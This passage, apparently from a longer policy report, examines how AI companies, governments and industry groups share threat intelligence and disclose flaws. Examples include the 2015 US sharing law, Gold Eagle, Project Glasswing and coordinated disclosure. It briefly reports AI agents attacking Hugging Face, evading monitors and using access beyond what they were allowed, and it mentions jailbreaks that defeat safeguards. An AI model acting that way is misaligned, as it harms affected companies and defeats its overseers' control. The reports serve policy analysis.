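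This law wouldn't have made OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in much faster, because the company went public a day after it made the connection, well within 72 hours. But OpenAI would have had to report an earlier, smaller case, the hijacked German website, once it knew about it. If it had noticed in May, that report would have come weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An investigator could also have asked about the 27 June alert without having to agree beforehand not to ask.

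## Do sharing groups and government clearinghouses work?

Sharing works best in groups whose members lose access if they stop contributing, but such groups shut out clinics and charities that have nothing to contribute. A free exchange run by the US government has lost almost two thirds of its participants since 2020. A newer American clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, handles software flaws found by AI tools but doesn't collect evidence of AI misuse.

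### Why rivals hold back

Suppose ten AI companies have each banned a different criminal gang and written an internal report about it. Sharing a report with the other nine costs a company $50,000, because staff must remove users' personal details, lawyers must check the text, and a leak could embarrass the company. Each of the other nine gains $10,000 from reading it, for a total of $90,000.

| What one company gains | If the other nine share | If nobody else shares |
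|---|---|---|
| It shares its report | $40,000 | –$50,000 |
| It keeps its report | $90,000 | $0 |

If everybody shares, each company gains a net $40,000. But whatever the others do, a company saves $50,000 by keeping its report to itself. If all ten reason this way, nobody shares anything. The same free-riding makes a free report on the payroll gang hard to fund, except that here the companies have already paid for the investigations.

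A law can reduce the cost of sharing, for instance by protecting companies from lawsuits. If the cost fell to $20,000, a company would gain $70,000 when everybody shared, but it would still save $20,000 by holding back. Legal protection alone therefore makes sharing more worthwhile but doesn't remove the incentive to leave it to others.

A group can instead restrict its reports to members who contribute. A company then gets $40,000 if it shares and nothing if it doesn't, so it shares. The rule works only because the group can exclude those that don't contribute, including a clinic that has no reports to share.

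Real companies have some motives to share that the example leaves out. They want favours returned, and if a rival also bans a gang, the gang can't move its work there. They also have extra worries about sharing, since a company that admits its model helped a criminal gives competitors a sales argument and plaintiffs evidence.

### The 2015 law and its lapses

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk of sharing for American companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), it protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust liability when they share threat data with the government or each other, and it exempts the data from public-records laws. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, adds that the law limits how regulators can use what companies submit. Sharing is voluntary, and companies that share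 must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

The law is in force, but only under a temporary extension. It expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of its original ten-year term. On 12 November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 in the bill that reopened the federal government, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again for three days before Congress extended it to the end of September. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

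Accounts differ on how often the law has lapsed. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports "a handful" of lapses, while some critics of the law write as if it had simply ended in 2025. Two is probably right, because Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) bases its count on guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs the government's side of the sharing. On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap that would extend the law.

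Few people in Congress oppose the information-sharing law itself. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long extension without a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension that the Senate version lacks. Paul's chairmanship is ending, and Matishak expects his successor to be Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored a ten-year extension. A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027 than it has for two years.

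The lapses are a rough test of how much the legal protections matter. If companies shared only because of those protections, sharing should have collapsed in October 2025. That month Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said it was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). A year later Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change".

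The lapses are a weak test, though. One lasted six weeks and the other three days, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the law. One Senate bill would have made the protections retroactive. Daniel and Andersen also deal mostly with companies that already share. Daniel thought the uncertainty might have discouraged others from starting, but nobody can count the companies that never joined.

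Business groups see more danger. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, describes a letter in which 35 groups told Congress that AI has shortened the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, so defenders must share information faster and need legal certainty to do so. The groups are describing their own lawyers' caution, which is real even if the lawyers exaggerate the risk.

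### How well the law fits AI

The 2015 law doesn't mention AI. It protects technical information about threats to computer systems, which would cover the address of the fake payroll page and probably the gang's methods. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he wants Congress to add new ones for things like distillation. The law excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and copying a chatbot's answers may fall under that exclusion.

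Other kinds of AI threat intelligence fall further outside the law. A user who asks a model how to make a pathogen more contagious isn't attacking a computer, so an AI company that tells its rivals about that user can't count on the law's protection. Ordinary fraud is a borderline case. If a gang uses a model to write fake investment advertisements but never breaks into any computer, the advertisements may not count as a cybersecurity threat.

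The duty to remove personal information also creates more work for AI companies than for security vendors. A list of malicious web addresses contains few personal details, but usage logs may include victims' names, addresses and email passwords, which the company must remove before sharing the logs.

Experts who spoke to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) for *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named uncertainty over liability as a main reason organisations hesitate to share what they know about AI tools. Bureaucracy Times's summary of that part notes that GAO listed long-term legal protection among 16 options for Congress but didn't mention that the current law was about to expire.

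### The government's automated exchange

CISA has run a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. Participants connect a server to the exchange to send and receive indicators, which their security equipment can use without anyone reading them. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, has reviewed the service every two years. The latest review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), is the fullest record of the service.

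| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65%, from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The number of indicators varied much more because it depended on one or two contributors. It fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022 after a federal agency that had supplied about nine million indicators stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection, which all participants can use, and 83% of those in the federal collection.

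The recovery is smaller than it looks. The platform added more than four million items to each of the two collections, and without those items the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million. If it sent the same items to both, as seems likely, the total includes them twice.

The exchange costs about $1 million a month to run, roughly $114,000 a year for each participant. That is within the range vendors charge for subscriptions that include their own investigations, whereas the exchange offers only indicators. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because some participants are sharing centres that pass the data on to members, and adding more participants would cost little. Even so, it shows that a public service becomes poor value when few people use it.

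The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. DHS OIG (2022) also found that the agency had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information, and CISA later started a programme meant to make indicators more relevant. Customers of paid feeds told Bouwman and colleagues that analysts with little time want a short list and an explanation, which millions of unexplained addresses don't provide.

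The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views on the service, and only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Those who replied called it useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to the exchange were probably the least likely to answer.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) is more favourable to the 2015 law. It concludes that the law "positively contributed" to sharing, and that organisations outside government previously had no readily available way to share. Its evidence is mostly that agencies wrote the required procedures, removed personal information and built the tools. None of this shows that the shared data stopped attacks. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the department had begun building the exchange under older powers, so the exchange can't be credited entirely to the law.

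The exchange's decline doesn't prove that the law failed, either. The law also protects companies that share directly with each other, and the inspector general's figures don't measure that sharing. A bank that left the government's exchange may have kept sharing through an industry group.

### Groups that industry runs

American industries have had their own sharing centres since the late 1990s, when a presidential directive encouraged them. Banking, health care, electricity and other industries each have one. Members report attacks, and the centre's analysts remove the victim's name and pass on the warning with a Traffic Light Protocol label that shows how widely it may be shared. If the payroll gang attacked a hospital that belonged to the health centre, other members could have the fake page's address that afternoon.

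The centres get most of their money from membership dues, which are often higher for larger members. A small clinic may pay far less than a vendor would charge, but it still has to join and have someone who can act on the warnings. Government funding can make a centre free to its members, but only while it lasts. The centre for American state and local governments began charging in 2025, after the federal government ended its funding.

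There is little public evidence of how many attacks the centres prevent, and their warnings stay inside the group. Members who find the warnings useful renew their membership, which suggests the centres are worth the fee but doesn't show what they do for anyone else.

The Cyber Threat Alliance deals with free-riding more strictly. Its members are security vendors, and each must contribute a minimum amount of intelligence to stay in. This applies the members-only rule from the example to direct competitors. A vendor can meet the quota with indicators that everybody already has, so the group also has to judge how useful the contributions are.

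AI companies have a similar body in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, threats to their systems, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if one company discovers a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, it can warn the others before anyone uses it against them.

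Outsiders see very little of this exchange. The Forum publishes general papers on safety methods, but members' reports to each other are private. The public doesn't know how many reports members send, which companies contribute a lot or a little, or whether a warning led anybody to ban a user. Publishing the number of warnings exchanged in a year isn't dangerous, unlike publishing a working method of defeating safeguards.

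Membership is also narrow. A small start-up, a company that hosts other firms' open-weight models or a Chinese developer may encounter the same gang but receive no warning. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, was not a member of the Forum when the agreement began.

### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, divide up customers or act together to shut someone out, so close competitors like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reason to be careful about meeting privately.

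Sharing technical warnings nevertheless carries fairly little antitrust risk. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a 2014 joint statement that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information are unlikely to break antitrust law, because the information is technical and very different from information about prices or output. The Internet Governance Project, a research group based at Georgia Tech that favours market solutions, goes further and calls the legal roadblocks "a myth". The 2015 law explicitly exempts sharing threat indicators and defensive measures, but not price-fixing, boycotts, or swapping customer lists and business plans.

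In practice, the risk depends on what the companies do with the information:

- **Low risk:** OpenAI tells Anthropic which email addresses the payroll gang used to open accounts, and Anthropic decides for itself whether to ban them.
- **Higher risk:** the companies agree that all of them will refuse to serve a particular customer. If the customer turns out to be a legitimate security firm that competes with one of them, this looks like a boycott.
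- **Outside the 2015 law's protection:** the companies agree to delay their next models until they have fixed a shared problem. They may have good safety reasons, but they would be agreeing about products.

The Project is therefore right that antitrust law doesn't explain why AI companies publish so little about misuse. A company can publish its own findings without anyone's agreement. But calling the roadblocks a myth goes too far, because an official statement of enforcement policy doesn't bind private plaintiffs or courts. The exemption in the 2015 law does bind them, but it doesn't cover information shared while the law has lapsed.

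### A proposal to share near misses

In August 2026 a group of more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the draft principles. Companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI, promptly notify affected organisations, and analyse the causes together. SAFE would turn the lessons into tests, detection rules and guidance, and could publish some of them, but no single vendor could control its findings.

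SAFE would fill the gap in near-miss reporting that California's law leaves. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that existing systems for reporting software flaws don't suit AI agents, because when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, "there's no patch to issue". Krell expects the most valuable reports to come from near misses, which companies otherwise never publish, such as when an agent probes a boundary and fails.

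The published guidance would benefit even a hospital that hasn't joined a sharing group, while the raw reports would stay confidential. This division is sensible, but it means SAFE can't get companies to contribute by shutting out those that don't, because a company that reports nothing can still read the guidance. SAFE might restore some incentive by giving the detailed findings first to members who contribute.

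SAFE is still a proposal, and its backers have asked the public to help write its rules. Even a finished scheme would miss incidents that a company didn't recognise. OpenAI's staff saw the 27 June alert and let the test continue, so they would probably not have reported it to SAFE.

### Four thousand volunteers

Open groups have also tried to share threat intelligence without dues or quotas. The largest that researchers have measured was the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which volunteers set up in early 2020 to stop criminals from exploiting the pandemic. It attracted more than 4,000 members and published a free list of malicious web domains. Bouwman, who led the study of paid feeds, examined the coalition with another group of researchers in *Helping Hands* (2022).

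Most of the list came from existing industry sources. Members also submitted domains, but the coalition checked each one automatically against VirusTotal, a service that shows whether security products already consider an address malicious. The check kept false alarms low, but it also rejected many new domains because nobody else had spotted them yet. The list shifted towards ordinary phishing, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of it was related to COVID-19.

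That small part was the most valuable because a larger share of it was new. Existing abuse-detection systems had already identified 58.4% of all the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1% of the COVID-19 ones.

Volunteers joined during an emergency, when many had time and a strong wish to help, so the study is weak evidence of whether 4,000 people would keep volunteering for years. Its finding about quality checks applies more widely. An exchange for AI misuse that accepted only information confirmed by a second source would reject much of what only AI companies know. People would have to read and judge the reports, which is slower and more expensive than an automatic check.

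### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the Treasury 30 days to form a voluntary "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with other agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent.

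The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in mid-July. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the Department of Defense, and outsiders report flaws through a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Officials said they would also use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws. The government had not said which AI developers were taking part, according to *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

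Coordination of this kind can reduce duplicate work. If five hospitals' suppliers scan the same open-source program with the same model, its unpaid maintainer may receive five reports of one flaw and spend a weekend working out that they match. In August, CISA and the Treasury released a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps validate them (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

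There is little evidence of results. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, and promised patching at unprecedented speed and scale. It gave no figures for flaws received or repaired, and didn't explain how Gold Eagle would protect the reports. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the promises were overblown, but said the clearinghouse could help organisations decide which repairs to make first.

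Companies may also fear the consequences of reporting. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank that reports its security flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 law limits both risks for the information it covers, so the bank's lawyers would have to decide whether a report qualifies and whether the law is in force when the bank submits it.

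Gold Eagle is mainly for reporting software flaws. It isn't meant to collect reports that a gang is using a chatbot to rob clinics, or that an AI agent has evaded its monitors. In the Hugging Face case, it would have been a suitable place to report the flaw that OpenAI's models exploited in another company's product, but not the agents' behaviour, which made the case alarming.

### Do clearinghouses concentrate power?

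The Internet Governance Project opposes Gold Eagle, arguing that government clearinghouses don't deliver useful information in time and that they expand the government's control over AI. Its main evidence for the first claim is the collapse of the automated exchange. It would prefer that defenders get direct access to powerful models, as they did when Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to check their own software.

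The record of the automated exchange shows the risks of relying on a few contributors and neglecting recruitment, but it is weaker evidence about a clearinghouse for flaws. A slower system can still help with flaws because a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it, whereas a report of a malicious address may be useless within hours. A flaw also has an identifiable owner who can fix it, while most recipients of a list of addresses have to guess whether it matters to them.

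The argument about control combines two separate parts of the executive order. One section covers the clearinghouse, and another creates a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can help it choose those partners. The Project reads the two as a system of gatekeeping, but the government could run the clearinghouse without the scheme, and the order states that the scheme doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

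However, the government has shown that it is willing to use stronger powers. Ten days after the order, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and its safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. The Project was writing during that dispute. The government did not use the clearinghouse in the dispute, but a company that has just lost a product for 18 days may still hesitate to voluntarily report its problems to the same government.

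A more specific danger, which the Project doesn't raise, comes from the role the order gives the National Security Agency in setting up the clearinghouse. The agency breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and a collection of unrepaired flaws would help it do both. Gold Eagle could ease this worry by publishing how many flaws it receives and how long it takes to tell the software's owner about each one.

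The Project's alternative also concentrates power, but in a company. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and the Project concedes that this "club governance" needs to change. Direct access helps organisations with staff who can run a model and fix what it finds. A rural clinic has nobody to do that, so it depends on its suppliers or the government under either approach.

### A fusion centre for biological threats

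In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same dispute. She argues that the government and Anthropic had to improvise in June because they had no shared facts and no routine way to exchange information. She proposes an AI threat fusion centre, a permanent body where officials and AI companies would combine what they know.

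Her main reason is biology. Cyberattacks are common and companies have reported them to each other for decades, but biological attacks are rare, and Hersman says government and industry have no established channel for sharing information about them. The most useful intelligence is also highly classified. An AI company might see a user ask detailed but lawful questions about growing a particular bacterium, and an intelligence agency might know that a hostile programme is struggling with that step, but neither would recognise the danger alone.

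This is a stronger argument for government involvement than any about payroll gangs. No vendor can buy the classified half of the evidence, and publishing the combined result could teach someone to make a weapon. The intelligence should therefore be a club good with very few members, even if taxpayers pay for it.

The same secrecy would make the centre hard to hold to account. If officials passed a company the name of an innocent researcher, the researcher might lose access to the model and never learn why. The centre would need an outside inspector with clearance to read its files, and a rule that stops the government from punishing a company using information the company volunteered. Hersman accepts that trust between the two sides is low, and describes the government's conduct in June as seemingly punitive and arbitrary. Companies probably won't contribute much unless the law restrains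 that conduct.

Cyber threats may require fewer new channels for sharing warnings. Michael Daniel told CyberScoop that "phishing is still phishing" may turn out to be the right conclusion even when AI writes the emails, in which case existing channels could carry the warnings. He added that AI-driven attacks might also be fundamentally different in some way, and that policymakers still had to find out.

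### An exchange that serves the public

Wehner's June essay proposes that governments found an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange to combine signals from AI developers, cloud platforms and other companies whose systems AI agents use. It would be modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, which pools reports of online scams. Wehner also wants governments to collect their own evidence from incidents, because companies share what they hold only when it suits them.

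An exchange could connect the parts of an attack that is split among several companies. If the payroll gang used the same email address with the company whose model wrote its emails, the company whose model built its fake page and the company that hosted the page, the exchange could spot the match. The Paris Peace Forum's planned index won't do this, because its partners will keep their own records.

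A public-interest exchange would still depend on companies choosing to contribute. It couldn't threaten to cut off companies that don't contribute without abandoning part of its purpose, so it would have the same weakness as the government's automated exchange. Public money could pay for staff to clean up the data, which would reduce the work for contributors, but companies would still have a reason to keep embarrassing cases to themselves.

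Congress could require companies that gather a lot of threat data, such as security firms and cloud providers, to share it under the 2015 law, a possibility the Congressional Research Service raises. It would make sense to include AI developers too. In the example of the ten companies, a requirement would give each company the $40,000 it can't get through voluntary sharing, and the clinic could read the reports as well.

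Requiring companies to share intelligence also has drawbacks. Companies would do the minimum. A vague requirement would produce millions of useless indicators, and a broad one would send private conversations to the government. Writing the rules also takes years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. The White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

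A narrow reporting duty would avoid most of these problems. When an AI company bans an account for attacking computer systems or stealing money, it could be required to send the exchange the indicators and a short description of the method within a few days, but not the conversations. By then the company has already investigated, and the user knows about the ban. Analysts at the exchange would compare the reports, warn likely victims and then publish the methods.

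## Who should hear first about a weakness that cannot yet be published?

The people who can fix a weakness should hear about it first, then the people it endangers, and then everyone else by a date set in advance. Paying for threat intelligence should not entitle anyone to hear sooner.

The strongest argument against treating all threat intelligence as a public good is that some of it helps attackers as soon as it is public. An AI company gives attackers little help by describing the payroll gang's methods after banning its accounts, but a researcher who describes an unrepaired flaw in a program shows criminals where to attack.

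Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same booking software, and a researcher finds a flaw that would let an intruder read patients' records. Only the software's maker can fix it. If the researcher publishes the details before it does, the clinics can do little except switch the software off, while criminals can ask an AI model to turn the description into a working attack. Sharing a public good with one more reader adds no cost, but an extra reader of these details may be an attacker.

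This argument justifies delaying publication until somebody has fixed the flaw, but it doesn't justify keeping the flaw secret forever or telling paying customers first.

### The 90-day convention

Security researchers usually handle the problem through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw first and publishing it later. The steps are:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw to make sure it is real, and judges how serious it is.
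2. The finder privately sends a report to whoever maintains the software.
3. The maintainer writes, tests and releases a repair, called a patch, usually with a short public notice.
4. Users install the patch.
5. The finder publishes the details.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the convention is to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. If the researcher found the booking flaw on 1 March, the details would come out on 30 May if the maker did nothing, or around 29 April if it released a patch on 15 March. The weeks after a patch matter because criminals can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what changed.

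The publication deadline pushes the maker to fix the flaw. Customers don't complain about flaws they have never heard of, so without a deadline a company could leave one in place for years. But if the maker misses the deadline, publication exposes the clinics to attack.

A firm that sells early warnings might instead tell its 20 subscribers about the flaw, so they could block attacks on their own networks. The other 980 clinics would stay exposed. The firm would also have a reason not to tell the maker, because a patch would make the warning worthless. It could avoid this conflict by reporting the flaw to the maker at once and selling subscribers temporary protection until the patch arrived. That is a reasonable business as long as it doesn't delay the patch.

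### Who got into Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic faced a harder version of this problem, because its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding flaws that the model itself was dangerous to share. Anthropic gave it to chosen defenders instead of releasing it to the public, under a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026).

The 11 launch partners were the Linux Foundation, the bank JPMorganChase, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and seven large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

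Anthropic explained its criteria more fully on 2 June, when it invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new group included industries mostly missing from the original one, such as power, water and health care.

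Choosing by the number of people at risk is a good rule, and it helps people outside the programme. If the maker of a clinic's operating system repairs a flaw, the clinic gets the patch even if it has never heard of Glasswing. But the rule misses companies such as a maker of specialised booking software for 1,000 clinics. That company will never reach 100 million people, and its security may be weaker than Apple's. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, but by June it had chosen about 200.

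Besides needing early access, some launch partners had business ties to Anthropic or stood to gain commercially. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early access gave them an advantage over smaller rivals. All five protect or run a huge number of computers, so choosing them was defensible. But Anthropic's announcements did not name the 40-odd other early members or the 150 later ones, so outsiders can't check whether a competitor with an equal need missed out.

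### What the members found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of these. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

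It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, according to those checks | 1,587 |
| Real, and as serious as the model thought | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that Anthropic passed on without a human check, because some maintainers had asked for reports straight away.

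Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. This was an early count, as most of the 90-day deadlines had not yet passed, and Anthropic thought it was missing some patches released without public notice. But some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The maintainers' backlog is a problem for the 90-day convention. Suppose a project receives 30 flaw reports a week and can repair ten, in the order they arrive. A report that arrives in week *t* waits about 2*t* weeks, because the backlog keeps growing. From about the seventh week, every new flaw would reach its 90-day deadline before the maintainers could repair it, and publishing on schedule would help attackers. A finder with a fast model should therefore send the worst flaws first and include a patch where it can. Many Glasswing partners already use the model to write patches.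 Duplicate reports also lengthen the queue, which is a good reason for Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, to sort them.

### Who should run the club?

Like the Internet Governance Project, Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast thinks Anthropic's club needs better governance. She said so at a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in June and cited a paper proposing criteria for "Responsible Advanced Access". Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for the work.

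On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access, and said Glasswing members would move into the level called Specialized Access. An organisation that was never invited can now apply. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and a rejected applicant would have a stronger position if an outside body applied published criteria and heard appeals.

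The question affects more than one company. OpenAI said in September that it would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them commercial reasons to please large customers.

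The US government can also overrule a company's choices, as it did when its export controls kept Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market from 12 to 30 June. According to Hersman, Anthropic disputed the government's reason, a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) that the company called narrow. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted by the Internet Governance Project). Several security experts objected that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

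The government may have been right to worry about the jailbreak. But a hospital supplier halfway through checking its code can't plan around rules the government improvises. A standing procedure could have stopped new users from joining while letting vetted defenders finish their work.

### The PHP leak

The usual process broke down in October 2026, when word of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP leaked before the fixes were out. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP. Security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models and reported them, and PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

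Until then only the maintainers could repair the flaws, so they were the right people to tell. The leak gave everyone else only enough information to worry. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. A large broadcaster has staff who can make that decision overnight, but a clinic whose website runs on PHP probably doesn't know that it does.

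Criminals stood to gain most from the early knowledge, because they could use a rumour about which program was weak to decide where to point an AI model. A security firm could also have profited by selling protection to frightened website owners. By 26 October, attackers had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

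A leak becomes more likely as more organisations learn the secret. If each organisation has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, telling 12 of them carries a 6% risk. Telling 50 raises the risk to 22%, and telling 200 raises it to 63%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a finder can't simply warn everyone at risk. Keeping the secret for less time also reduces the risk, because each extra week gives each organisation another chance to leak.

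PHP's code is public, so after 21 October, when the patches were out, anyone could compare the versions and confirm that the flaws had been real without relying on the finders' word. Researchers could also reconstruct how the maintainers had handled them.

### The secret weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and messages private. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said the findings were not an immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not identify the affected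 systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Coordinated disclosure doesn't fit this case well because many products contain the same mathematics and there is no single maintainer to tell. Even the finders don't expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would expire long before most hospitals and banks were ready.

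The US government could act on the early warning. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). Eight technology companies, including Apple, Cloudflare and Microsoft, backed the move the same day (Paoletto 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Most other organisations learned only that they should hurry. Ordinary people can't do much with the details. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that those who use reputable services and install automatic updates will get the new protection without doing anything (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

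Anyone who knew on 1 December what the NSA would say the next day could have made money on both bitcoin and cybersecurity shares, much like the hedge funds that paid for early news from Washington. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell by more than 10% on 3 December to under $51,000 (Tangermann's *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, 2026). Two days later it was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November (Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026), though much of that fall came before the NSA's warning. Cybersecurity shares soared (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending*, 2026). It is not known whether anybody profited from hearing early, and it would be hard to find out without a record of who heard and when.

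The NSA could benefit in a different way, because it also breaks codes. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the agency had subverted a public cryptographic standard so that it could read supposedly secure messages (Kostyuk and Landau 2022, *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*). An agency with that record has a reason to keep a useful weakness secret. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*), a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

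Telling the government first was still defensible, because it has classified networks to protect and can warn allies, as it warned Britain. But the companies' findings also concern NIST, the civilian agency that sets cryptographic standards, and Soghoian argues that NIST should speak for the government on the subject. He also wants cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them.

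*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post based on two anonymous sources, reports that the NSA is considering a right to a "first look" at any significant AI finding in code-breaking, and security clearances for people who do the work. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". A first look would be reasonable if it lasted a few weeks and NIST got the same look. Without a time limit, the NSA could decide how long everyone else stays exposed to a weakness.

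### What publication would let outsiders check

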